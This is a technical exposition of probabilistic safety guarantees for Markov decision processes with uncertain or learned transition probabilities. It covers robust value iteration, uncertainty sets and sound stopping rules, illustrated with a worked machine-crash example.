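# Probabilistic safety guarantees when transition probabilities are uncertain or learned

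## Safety probabilities when the transition probabilities are not known

A probabilistic safety guarantee is an upper limit on the chance that a system enters a state it should never enter. Engineers ask for such limits when they cannot rule out an accident. Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* gives the example of an airbag whose chance of failing to deploy within 0.02 seconds must not exceed one in a million. In Jansen's *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty (Meets Neurosymbolic AI)* (2024), a delivery drone may crash with a probability of at most 0.001%. To calculate whether a system meets such a limit, engineers need a model of it, which consists largely of the probabilities of individual events, such as a part failing or a repair working. Classical methods take these probabilities as given. In practice, people estimate them from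 records or a learning algorithm produces them, and they are partly wrong. This section is about what can still be guaranteed despite those errors.

### Markov chains, decision processes and policies

A Markov chain is a finite set of states, each with a probability distribution over the next state. The next state depends only on the current one. In a Markov decision process (MDP), each state offers one or more actions, each with its own distribution over the next state. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) call the induced Markov chain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The unsafe probability is the probability, under a given policy and model, of ever reaching an unsafe state, or of reaching one within a stated number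 of steps.

Write V(s) for the unsafe probability from state s, and P(s, s′) for the transition probabilities under the policy. Whatever happens later, the system first takes one step, so V at a state is the average of V over the possible next states:

V(s) = Σ P(s, s′) V(s′), summed over all s′, with V(s) = 1 if s is unsafe.

V must also be set to 0 wherever no path leads to an unsafe state, because a state that loops to itself forever satisfies V = V for any number. Model checkers therefore start by searching the graph for states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1, as Kwiatkowska and Parker describe, before calculating the remaining probabilities.

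### A machine that works, faults and may crash

The following machine has four states: Work, Fault, Done and Crash. In Work it is doing a job, and its operator can run it fast or cautiously. The operator has no choice of action in Fault. Done and Crash are final, and Crash is the unsafe state.

| State and action | to Done | to Fault | to Work | to Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work, fast | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0 |
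| Work, cautious | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.938 | 0 |
| Fault | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Under the policy that always chooses fast, the equations are V(Work) = 0.88 V(Work) + 0.02 V(Fault) and V(Fault) = 0.05 + 0.95 V(Work). The first reduces to V(Fault) = 6 V(Work). Substituting this into the second gives 5.05 V(Work) = 0.05, so V(Work) = 1/101, about 0.0099. The same steps for cautious give V(Work) = 3/253, about 0.0119.

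The cautious policy is therefore more likely to lead to a crash eventually. It lowers the chance of a fault per step by 40% but halves the chance of finishing, so the machine is exposed to faults for longer. If d is the probability of finishing in a step, f that of a fault and c that of a crash after a fault, then the probability of eventually crashing is V(Work) = fc/(d + fc), which depends only on the ratio of fc to d. Within two steps, however, the cautious policy is safer, with a crash probability of 0.0006 compared with 0.001 under the fast policy. This is why, as Kwiatkowska and Parker note, a policy without memory is enough when the question is whether the system ever reaches a state, but the policy needs to count steps when their number is limited.

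Larger models have too many equations to solve this way, so most tools use value iteration. It starts with 1 on the unsafe states and 0 everywhere else, puts these values into the right-hand side of the equation, and repeats with the results. (If the policy is still open, each round takes the best or worst action in each state.) After n rounds the value at s is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps, so the values climb towards V from below. For the fast policy, Work has the value 0.001 after two rounds, 0.00188 after three, 0.0060 after ten and 0.0098 after fifty. Every intermediate value is too low, so none of them can guarantee safety. Many programs also stop as soon as the values hardly change. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that this test can give arbitrarily wrong results.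 With a tolerance of 0.001 it would stop here after the third round, at less than a fifth of the true value. The remedy is to compute an upper bound as well. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) provides, for any finite MDP, upper and lower bounds that a separate program can check. The same principle works for the machine. If the proposed upper bounds are 0.01 for Work and 0.06 for Fault, the right-hand sides are 0.01 and 0.0595. Neither value has risen, which proves that the true values are no higher than the proposed bounds.

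### Randomness in the system and ignorance about it

Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of the system itself, which the transition probabilities describe. Nobody can tell whether the next job will end in Done or in Crash, however much they study the machine. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which probabilities are right, and more data reduce it. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference with a car in *Decision-making under uncertainty*. The same force does not always bring the car to the same speed, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Its mass is known only to be between 950 and 1,050 kg, which is epistemic uncertainty, and a better scale would narrow the range. They add that if nothing indicates which masses are more likely, there is no logical ground for putting a probability distribution on them.

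An MDP with estimated transition probabilities contains both kinds of uncertainty, because its outcomes are random and the probabilities of those outcomes are not known exactly. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this with a choice between several coins. A player who knows the bias of each coin picks the best one and may still lose. If the biases are unknown, the player also cannot tell which coin is best or what the chance of winning is with any of them.

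The line between chance and what the operator can find out depends on the model, as *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) explicitly notes. Suppose an experienced technician handles some of the machine's faults and a trainee handles the rest. In a model with a single Fault state, the difference between them is part of the chance of 0.05. If the state also records who is handling the fault, the operator can look up some of what had looked like chance.

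### What estimated frequencies deliver

The obvious way to deal with unknown transition probabilities is to observe action a in state s a number of times and use the fraction of cases in which s′ followed as the estimate of P(s, a, s′). These fractions add up to one, so the equation for V has a solution as before. That solution looks exactly like the solution for a known model, and nothing in it indicates how far it is from the true value.

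Suppose an engineer knows the probabilities in Work exactly, runs the machine fast, and has records of 20 faults. The true chance of a crash after a fault is 0.05, but the records may show more or fewer crashes than that:

| Crashes in 20 faults | Chance of such records | Estimated crash probability | Computed unsafe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.05 | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.10 | 0.0196 |
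| 3 or more | 8% | 0.15 or more | 0.0291 or more |

In more than a third of cases, the engineer would report that the machine cannot crash. A transition that does not occur in the data gets probability 0, which Jansen calls the key problem of learning by counting. Large samples reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even a careful interval estimate cannot prove that a transition does not exist, however many observations lack it, and that the usual solution is to assume a lower bound on all nonzero transition probabilities.

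The computed values average 0.0098 over all possible records, which is very near the true value, so the bias is negligible. Their standard deviation is about 0.0095, almost as large as the true value, and this scatter causes nearly all the error. Other models can have more bias and more scatter, because V is not a linear function of the transition probabilities. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, reports formulas by Mannor and colleagues that approximate the bias and variance of values computed this way for a fixed policy. An analyst can use these formulas to build approximate error bars.

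Estimation errors also affect the choice of policy. Badings and colleagues warn that optimal policies are usually highly sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities. In the machine example, if the fault probability under fast were estimated at 0.025 instead of 0.02, with the extra 0.005 taken from the probability of staying in Work, the computed unsafe probability of fast would be 0.0123. The engineer would then switch to cautious, which is less safe. Picking the policy with the lowest computed risk makes the error worse, because a policy is more likely to be picked if its risk happens to be underestimated. Kwiatkowska and Parker say that policies computed from a model are guaranteed to be correct "at least with respect to the specified model". When the model's probabilities are estimated from observed frequencies, this guarantee gives little assurance about the real system.

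### The two-layer guarantee

A guarantee that survives estimation has to account for both kinds of uncertainty. Its standard form is this: with confidence 1 − δ over the data, the unsafe probability under this policy is at most λ. With D for the data, M for the true model, π for the policy and s₀ for the initial state,

Pr over D [ V(s₀) under π in M ≤ λ(D) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The number λ bounds a probability over runs. If the bound is correct and the machine and policy stay the same, at most a fraction λ of jobs will end in Crash in the long run. The number δ bounds a probability over data sets. If many engineers each collected their own records from the same machine and followed the same procedure, in the long run at most a fraction δ of them would report a λ that is too low. Budde and colleagues define the reliability of a statistical procedure this way, as the share of correct results when one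 repeats the whole procedure many times.

The unsafe probability of the fast policy is 1/101 for every one of these engineers, but their values of λ differ because each computes it from different records. Once an engineer announces a λ of, say, 0.02, that claim is either true or false, and the confidence of 1 − δ describes the method that produced it. Budde and colleagues found that many tools that estimate probabilities by simulation err more often than their stated confidence allows, often because they rely on the central limit theorem, which holds only approximately for a finite sample.

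The same form of guarantee appears in many settings. Kueffner and colleagues use a two-sided version, the PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, in which the reported value lies within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ. A safety claim needs only the upper side. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) considers systems with continuous states, where the data are samples of the random disturbances that act on the system. It also bounds the probability of staying safe with confidence 1 − δ over the samples.

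The two numbers can be added to give a single guarantee about the procedure. Suppose that λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and that a procedure approves a machine only if its computed bound is at most 0.01. Then the probability, over both the data and one later job, that the procedure approves the machine and the machine then crashes is at most 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. This guarantee does not limit the crash probability of a particular machine to 0.06 once it has passed.

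If a thousand identical machines each do one job and the bound is correct with λ = 0.01, the expected number of crashes is at most ten. If the bound is wrong, it is wrong for all thousand machines, and neither λ nor δ limits how many of them crash. Averaging over many jobs evens out bad luck but doesn't correct a wrong model. A guarantee with λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 therefore differs from one with λ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, even though λ + δ is the same in both.

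One principled way to merge the layers is to score a policy with a risk measure, a rule that turns a random result into a single number and so determines how much the bad cases weigh. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) does this by treating the unknown transition probabilities as random variables. The score depends on both their distribution and the risk measure, so the analyst has to defend both choices.

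### From data to a bound

Most methods for learned MDPs reach the two-layer guarantee by the same route, which Kueffner and colleagues summarise as sample, infer, solve. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, set out its logic:

1. Data: record transitions and count them.
2. Uncertainty set: from the counts, build a set of transition functions that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, for instance by putting an interval around each frequency.
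3. Worst-case calculation: find the highest unsafe probability that any model in the set gives, with a modified form of value iteration.
4. Bound: report that highest value as λ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true model, and the highest unsafe probability in the set is then an upper bound on the true model's unsafe probability. Schnitzer and colleagues state the result for the value a policy achieves, where the worst case is a lower bound instead. Whether the set contains the true model does not depend on the policy, so the bound holds for all policies at once, including any chosen after seeing the data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this approach to build a shield, a filter that blocks risky actions, from a fixed data set.

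The intervals needed for such a guarantee can be wide. In Jansen's example, 13 of 20 observed transitions lead to one state. The observed frequency is 0.65 and the true probability is 0.7, but with an error probability of 1% for the whole model, the interval runs from 0.24 to 1. A set of models built from such intervals includes very bad ones, and these determine the worst-case result.

Suppose the machine's records give a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.10 for the crash probability in Fault, and the probabilities in Work are known exactly. The unsafe probability increases with the crash probability, so the worst model in the set has a crash probability of 0.10. Under the fast policy, the unsafe probability in that model is 2/102. The engineer can then state with 95% confidence that a job ends in a crash with probability at most 0.0196, about twice the true figure.

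## Ways to describe a set of possible transition probabilities

The engineer's range of 0.02 to 0.10 for the crash probability was an uncertainty set for a single number. Most models contain many uncertain probabilities, and the analyst has to decide which combinations of values are possible. An uncertain MDP, also called a robust MDP, is an MDP with a set of possible transition functions instead of one. Each function in this uncertainty set gives an ordinary MDP. Suilen and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an imagined opponent, called nature, chooses transition probabilities from the set to make the outcome as bad as possible for the agent. If the set is larger than necessary, nature can choose probabilities that cannot occur in reality, and the bound comes out too high.

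### Intervals for single transitions

An interval MDP gives every transition probability a lower and an upper bound. Nature may choose any values within these bounds, provided that the probabilities for each state and action sum to one. Suppose the engineer now also doubts the probabilities for running the machine fast, but has no practical doubt about those for running it cautiously, because the machine has been run that way for so long.

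| State and action | to Done | to Fault | to Work | to Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work, fast | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.85 to 0.91 | 0 |
| Work, cautious | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.938 | 0 |
| Fault | 0 | 0 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.03 to 0.07 |

If an analyst sets each interval separately, some bounds may be impossible to reach. Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes*, call a bound tight if some permitted distribution attains it, and they give a rule for tightening the others. If the engineer had written 0.80 to 0.95 for staying in Work, no permitted distribution could attain either bound, because the combined probability of Done and Fault is between 0.09 and 0.15. Tightening would change the interval to 0.85 to 0.91 without excluding any permitted distribution. All the bounds in the table are tight. For fast,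 the permitted distributions form a rectangle whose four corners combine the lowest or highest probability of Done with the lowest or highest probability of Fault.

Intervals work well when each transition probability is bounded separately, for example by a manufacturer's tolerance or an expert's range for one kind of failure. They also arise when an analyst simplifies a model by merging states. Zacchia Lun and colleagues shrink large Markov chains this way and use the range of the merged states' transition probabilities as the interval. Suppose a crash follows 3% of the faults that a technician handles and 7% of those that a trainee handles. If a model merges both cases into a single Fault state, its crash probability lies between 0.03 and 0.07. The probability can differ from one fault to the next, so it matters whether the model allows it to change at every step.

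Intervals do not capture how errors in different transition probabilities are related. They allow Done to have its lowest probability and Fault its highest in the same model, even if the data make that combination much less plausible than either value alone.

Before intervals were used for learned models, Jonsson and Larsen (1991) introduced interval Markov chains as specifications, in which each interval contained the probabilities that an acceptable implementation could have. Givan, Leach and Dean (2000) studied the version with actions, which they called bounded-parameter MDPs. *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues, 2017) requires each transition either to be impossible or to have a lower bound above zero. All models in the set then have the same possible transitions, which makes the worst case simpler to calculate.

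### One margin for a whole distribution

An L1 set contains every distribution whose absolute differences from an estimated distribution, summed over all next states, total at most d. Because probabilities sum to one, any increase for some next states requires an equal decrease for others, so at most d/2 of probability can move.

Such a set expresses how accurate an estimate is overall, but not that some transitions are better known than others. Suppose the estimate for fast is 0.10 for Done, 0.02 for Fault and 0.88 for Work, and d is 0.04. Nature can then move 0.02 of probability, which would raise the chance of finishing by a fifth, but would double the chance of a fault or remove faults altogether. To cover all four corners of the engineer's intervals, d would have to be 0.06, and nature could then raise the fault probability to 0.05. This is a serious drawback for safety because dangerous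 transitions are often rare.

### Likelihood sets and ellipsoids

A likelihood set contains the distributions under which the recorded data would not be too improbable. Suppose the engineer has records of 1,000 fast steps, of which 100 ended in Done, 20 in Fault and 880 in Work. If p, q and r are the probabilities of these three outcomes, the likelihood of the records is proportional to p¹⁰⁰ q²⁰ r⁸⁸⁰. The observed frequencies make this as large as possible. Other distributions, with Work taking up the difference, do worse:

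| Done | Fault | Likelihood compared with the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 7 times lower |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 13 times lower |
| 0.08 | 0.03 | 71 times lower |

One possible set contains every distribution whose likelihood is at least 1/20 of the maximum. This set includes the first two rows but not the third. The intervals allow all three, including the third, which is the most dangerous because the machine finishes least often and faults most often. The cut-off of 1/20 is arbitrary; when an analyst builds the set from data, the required confidence determines the cut-off.

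An ellipsoidal set approximates the likelihood set with a quadratic formula. It contains the distributions for which the sum of (p − p̂)²/p̂ over the next states stays below a limit, where p̂ is the estimate and p the candidate value. Dividing by p̂ makes the set narrow in the direction of rare transitions. The approximation is good when data is plentiful but can fail badly when it is scarce. If the records contain 20 faults and no crash, p̂ for a crash is 0, so the formula divides by zero, and the sum stays finite only if the crash probability is also 0. The likelihood set with the cut-off of 20 still allows crash probabilities up to 0.139, if the analyst has listed Crash as a possible next state.

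Researchers began using these sets in the theory of MDPs in the early 2000s. Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* proposed an algorithm whose solutions are guaranteed to be robust to errors in the estimated probabilities. Iyengar independently developed a similar theory. The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) credits both works with introducing sets based on likelihoods, norms and divergences (measures of how far one distribution is from another), and considers such sets better than polytopes, which are sets defined by linear inequalities. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) later built a confidence region from the observed history of an MDP and computed a policy with the highest worst-case performance over that region.

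### A finite list of candidate models

Sometimes the analyst knows that one of a few models is right but not which one. A multi-environment MDP is a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition functions. Suilen and colleagues report that roboticists use such lists to represent the different worlds a robot may be in.

Suppose the machine is one of two builds, but its nameplate is missing, so we don't know which. Both finish with probability 0.10 per step when they run fast. The old build faults with probability 0.01 per step, and 7% of its faults end in a crash. The new build faults with probability 0.03 per step, and 3% of its faults end in a crash. The formula fc/(d + fc) from the first section gives an unsafe probability of 0.0070 for the old build and 0.0089 for the new one. Either way, the unsafe probability under the fast policy is at most 0.0089.

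The list keeps the link between frequent faults and harmless faults, which separate intervals would lose, but it contains nothing between or beyond the candidates. Adding the values in between can raise the worst-case unsafe probability. A machine halfway between the two builds has a fault probability of 0.02 and a crash probability of 0.05, and its unsafe probability is 0.0099, higher than that of either build.

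Operations researchers often give each candidate a weight and look for a policy with the best weighted average. *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle, 2021) describes exact methods that use mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. It also notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size. An average is not enough for a safety guarantee, because a good result in one environment can hide a bad one in another.

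### Rectangular and non-rectangular sets

If the engineer replaces the two builds with intervals that contain both, the fault probability ranges from 0.01 to 0.03 and the crash probability from 0.03 to 0.07. The set then also includes models that combine the new build's frequent faults with the old build's dangerous ones. The worst-case unsafe probability rises to 0.0206, more than twice the worse build's.

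This happens because the intervals form a rectangular set, in which the choice at one state and action does not restrict the choice at any other. Formally, the uncertainty set U is the Cartesian product of separate sets, one for each state s and action a:

U = ⨉ U(s, a), over all states s and actions a.

The name "rectangular" comes from geometry, where the product of two intervals is a rectangle. A set is rectangular by state if it is a product of one set for each state. The transition probabilities for different actions in the same state may then depend on each other, but those for different states may not.

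Suilen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model whose state s₀ offers actions a and b. Action a leads to s₁ with probability x and otherwise back to s₀. Action b leads to s₁ with probability y and otherwise to s₂. From s₂ the system returns to s₀ with probability z and otherwise stays where it is. They give three uncertainty sets:

| Set | Constraints | Rectangular |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | x, y and z each between 0.1 and 0.9 | by state and action |
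| U2 | x between 0.1 and 0.4; y = 2x; z between 0.1 and 0.9 | by state only |
| U3 | x between 0.1 and 0.4; y = 2x; z = x | no |

U1 is an interval MDP. In U2, choosing x fixes y, but both belong to s₀, so nature can still choose z freely. In U3, a single choice fixes the probabilities in two different states.

Interval MDPs are always rectangular by state and action. L1, likelihood and ellipsoidal sets are also rectangular in this way if each state and action has its own margin or cut-off. A single cut-off for the likelihood of all the data makes the set non-rectangular, because a large deviation in one transition distribution reduces how far the others can deviate. Multi-environment MDPs are generally non-rectangular, as are most parametric MDPs, in which several transitions share unknown parameters. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) also lists r-rectangular sets,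 in which every transition distribution is a mixture of r unknown distributions with known weights. Nature chooses the r distributions independently, but each can affect many states.

An analyst can always enclose a non-rectangular set in a rectangular one. If the original set contains the true model, so does the larger set, and a safety bound computed from the larger set is still valid. However, the bound is looser, and the policy may be worse. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) warns that policies computed this way are over-conservative and may perform poorly on new data.

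### What rectangularity makes easier

If the set is rectangular by state and action, nature can choose the worst distribution for each state and action separately, so the value equation from the first section needs only a small extra optimisation at each step. Without rectangularity, a choice that hurts the agent in one state may help it in another, so nature has to choose the distributions for all states together.

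Wiesemann and colleagues worked out the consequences for choosing and evaluating policies. Evaluating a policy means computing its worst-case value. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy uses no randomness.

| Uncertainty set | Rectangular | Policies that suffice | Evaluating a policy |
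|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | by state and action | memoryless, deterministic | polynomial time |
| Convex | by state only | memoryless, randomised | polynomial time |
| Convex | no | with memory, randomised | NP-hard |
| Non-convex | by state and action | memoryless, deterministic | NP-hard |
| Non-convex | by state only | with memory, randomised | NP-hard |
| Non-convex | no | with memory, randomised | NP-hard |

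Memory helps when the transition probabilities in different states depend on the same unknown factor. If the machine has faulted often in the current job, it is more likely to be the new build, and a policy with memory can use this to choose its actions.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* notes that, in general, even approximately evaluating a policy is NP-hard without some assumption about the set. NP-hardness describes the hardest cases in a class, so some sets can still be easy to work with. For example, a list of two builds is non-convex and non-rectangular, but an engineer can evaluate the fast policy by computing its unsafe probability once for each build. Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one.

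The table holds for discounted rewards and static uncertainty, where nature fixes the probabilities once. Discounting multiplies a reward received after t steps by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1, so distant events count for little. An unsafe probability is not discounted, so a crash after a thousand steps counts as much as one after two. Suilen and colleagues say that extending results from discounted rewards to reachability is usually straightforward if all models in the set have the same possible transitions. The running times do not carry over automatically. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* computes a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in several quantities, including 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

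Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, point out that earlier polynomial-time results for discounted rewards concerned approximate solutions and treated the precision and the discount factor as constants. For convex sets defined by linear inequalities and rectangular by state and action, which include interval and L1 sets, they prove that a linear program evaluates a memoryless policy exactly in polynomial time. Deciding whether any policy reaches a given worst-case value is in NP, so a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for that decision would also solve parity games, a class of games on graphs for which no such algorithm has been found despite long effort.

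### Whether nature sees the agent's last action

For sets that are rectangular by state only, the worst case also depends on what nature knows when it chooses the transition probabilities. Suilen and colleagues show this with a state in which both actions lead to a reward of either 50 or 100. Action a gives 50 with probability x and 100 otherwise, while action b gives 100 with probability x and 50 otherwise. Nature chooses a single x between 0.1 and 0.9 for both actions.

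If nature sees the action first, it sets x to 0.9 after a and to 0.1 after b. The expected reward is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55 in both cases, and the link between the actions has no effect. If nature chooses x without seeing the action, raising x lowers the expected reward of a and raises that of b by the same amount, so nature's best choice is 0.5 and the agent's expected reward is 75.

If the agent tosses a coin to choose its action, its expected reward is 75 for every x, whereas an agent that always picks a gets only 55 if nature knows its policy. This is why the table lists randomised policies as necessary for sets that are rectangular by state only. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the usual convention, under which nature knows the policy's probabilities but not the action that the agent draws. Rasouli and Saghafian show that randomising does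 not help the agent if nature has perfect information about its actions. Suilen and colleagues add that many works do not state their convention, although the optimal policy and its value both depend on it.

An analyst who doesn't know which convention fits can assume that nature sees the action. This gives nature more power, so the resulting safety bound is valid under either convention, though it may be higher than necessary. Hahn and colleagues define nature this way for interval MDPs, where seeing the action makes no difference to the worst case. In the machine's case, the intervals for the action "fast" don't restrict the distribution for "cautious", so nature can choose the worst distribution for each action in advance.

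## Computing the worst-case probability of an unsafe outcome

If the uncertainty set is rectangular by state and action, a modified form of value iteration can find the worst-case probability of an unsafe outcome in an interval MDP. At each state, it uses the allowed transition probabilities that make an unsafe outcome most likely, which avoids having to evaluate the interval MDP's infinitely many models one by one.

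### Value iteration against an opponent

For a known model and a fixed policy, V(s) is the average of V over the next states. In an uncertain MDP, nature picks the distribution that makes this average as high as possible, and the operator picks the action for which nature's best result is lowest:

V(s) = min over a of [ max over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

As before, V is 1 on unsafe states and 0 on states from which the operator can avoid them forever, whatever nature does. Robust value iteration starts from the same values as ordinary value iteration and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. To evaluate a given policy, the engineer drops the minimum and uses the policy's action.

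Because the set is rectangular, nature's separate choices combine into one model in the set, and that model attains the computed value. Without rectangularity, the result is only an upper bound on the worst case. The algorithm lets nature choose again at every step. For interval MDPs, this gives the same worst case as a single choice for the whole run.

### Solving nature's problem by sorting

Each round contains an inner problem for every state and action, namely to find the distribution in U(s, a) with the highest average. For intervals, sorting solves it. Suilen and colleagues spell out the version for an agent who collects rewards. For safety the order is reversed:

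1. Sort the next states by their current value, the most dangerous first.
2. Give every next state its lower bound. The probability left over is the budget.
3. Go down the list and raise each next state to its upper bound until the budget runs out. The last one to be raised may get only part of its increase.

When the machine runs fast, the lower bounds add up to 0.94, which leaves a budget of 0.06. With the final values of V, the calculation is:

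| Next state | V | Lower bound | Upper bound | Share of the budget | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.0938 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Work | 0.0256 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Done | 0 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.08 |

In Fault, the budget is 0.04, and all of it goes to Crash, raising its probability to 0.07. No other permitted distribution is worse, because any further permitted change would move probability from a more dangerous next state to a less dangerous one.

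Sorting also avoids enumerating the corners of the set. The worst case always occurs at some corner, but a set defined by intervals can have exponentially many. If an action has 21 possible next states, each with a probability between 1/42 and 1/14, the set has almost 3.9 million corners, while the algorithm sorts 21 numbers.

Other uncertainty sets need different algorithms for the inner problem. For an L1 set, nature moves d/2 of probability from the least dangerous next states to the most dangerous one. With the earlier margin of 0.04 around the estimate for fast, the probability of Fault rises to 0.04 and that of Done falls to 0.08. If the crash probability is again 0.07, the worst-case unsafe probability is 0.0338. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) proves that the inner problem can be solved in polynomial time for any set defined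 by linear inequalities, and also for balls such as the L2 ball, which limits the sum of squared differences from an estimate.

### The preferred action reverses

With nature's choices fixed, the formula fc/(d + fc) from the first section gives the worst-case values:

| Policy | Unsafe probability with the original values | Worst case over the intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.0099 | 0.0256 |
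| Always cautious | 0.0119 | 0.0165 |

Fast is safer according to the original values, but cautious has the better guarantee. The chance of a crash after a fault is the same for both actions, so the safer action is the one with fewer faults per finished job, f/d. For cautious, f/d is known to be 0.24. For fast, it is 0.20 with the original values but 0.375 in the worst case. More data on crashes after faults would therefore lower both worst-case probabilities without changing which action has the better guarantee, while more data on fast running could change which one does.

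The reversal does not show that cautious is the safer way to run the real machine. If the original values are correct, switching to cautious raises the unsafe probability from 0.0099 to 0.0119. But it also lowers the upper bound the engineer can guarantee from 0.0256 to 0.0165.

### When to stop

For the policy that always runs fast, robust value iteration gives Work the values 0, 0.0021 and 0.0040 in the first three rounds. As in ordinary value iteration, the third value covers only crashes within three steps. It is less than a sixth of the true worst-case probability, so stopping there would understate the danger.

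Stopping when the values hardly change is as unreliable here as for a known model. With a tolerance of 0.001, the calculation would stop after the eleventh round at 0.0145, and an engineer who required at most 0.02 would approve a machine whose worst case is 0.0256. Early stopping can also produce the wrong policy. With the original probabilities and a free choice of action, value iteration selects cautious through the 23rd round and switches to fast, the correct action, in the 24th.

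A sound method computes an upper value as well. It starts with 1 everywhere except in states that cannot reach Crash, and applies the same equation. For fast, the two values of Work develop as follows:

| Round | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.0040 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.0135 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.0251 | 0.0409 |
| 100 | 0.02557 | 0.02582 |

After every round, the true worst case lies between the two values, so the engineer can stop at any time and report the upper one. Meggendorfer and colleagues call such a method an anytime algorithm if the gap also eventually shrinks to zero.

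The upper value falls slowly because it starts so high. In practice, guessing an upper bound and checking it is often faster, as in the optimistic value iteration that Meggendorfer and colleagues implement. Suppose the guess is 0.026 for Work and 0.0945 for Fault. One round with the worst-case transition probabilities gives 0.02598 and 0.09418. Neither value has risen, which proves that the probability of an unsafe outcome under fast is at most 0.026 in every model in the set.

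### End components

An end component is a set of states in which the operator can keep the run forever. End components can stop the upper values from converging to the correct value. Suppose the operator wants to maximise the worst-case probability of finishing the job and may also wait, which leaves the machine in Work. The correct value is 0.9835, achieved by always running cautiously. The upper value of Work starts at 1 and stays there in every round, because waiting leads back to Work. The lower value climbs to 0.9835, so the gap between the two never closes.

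Merging each end component into a single state and deleting the actions that stay inside it solves this problem. In the example, this deletes waiting, and the upper value then falls to 0.9835. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that this method, originally developed for ordinary MDPs, also works for uncertain MDPs if all distributions for a state and action have the same support, meaning that they allow the same transitions and differ only in their probabilities. If the sets of distributions also contain their boundaries, their algorithm gives lower and upper bounds on the worst case after every round and reaches any desired precision.

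When the operator minimises the probability of a crash and is allowed to wait, the correct value is 0, because an operator who waits forever never crashes. Without a correction, the upper value would settle at 0.0165, so a graph search at the start finds the states where the operator can avoid a crash forever and sets their values to 0. This result is correct but useless in practice, because an operator who only waits never does the job. An engineer who allows waiting therefore also has to require that the job gets done.

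### Intervals that include zero

If an interval starts at 0, nature can remove the transition altogether, which can make the worst-case bound useless. Suppose the lower bound for Done under fast shrinks and the interval for staying in Work widens to match. At a lower bound of 0.01, the worst-case unsafe probability of fast is 0.17. At 0.001 it is 0.68, and at 0 it is 1, because nature can keep the machine running until it crashes.

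Zero bounds also break the method of merging states. Nature can now confine a run to part of an end component, so states that used to have the same value may have different ones. For maximising a total reward over sets defined by linear inequalities, Meggendorfer and colleagues give an efficient algorithm with a sound stopping rule. Minimising an unsafe probability is harder, because it amounts to minimising a total reward, with a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state. For minimisation, they give an efficient algorithm without a stopping rule and another that has one but may take exponential space, and they conjecture that a better method exists. Upper values that start at 1 remain valid bounds after every round, but they may settle above the true worst case.

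For uncertainty sets with curved boundaries, a worst model may not exist. In an example adapted from Meggendorfer and colleagues, a system crashes with probability x in each step, finishes with probability x² and otherwise continues. The probability that it eventually crashes is 1/(1 + x), which approaches 1 as x approaches 0. At x = 0, however, the system never crashes, so the crash probability can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it.

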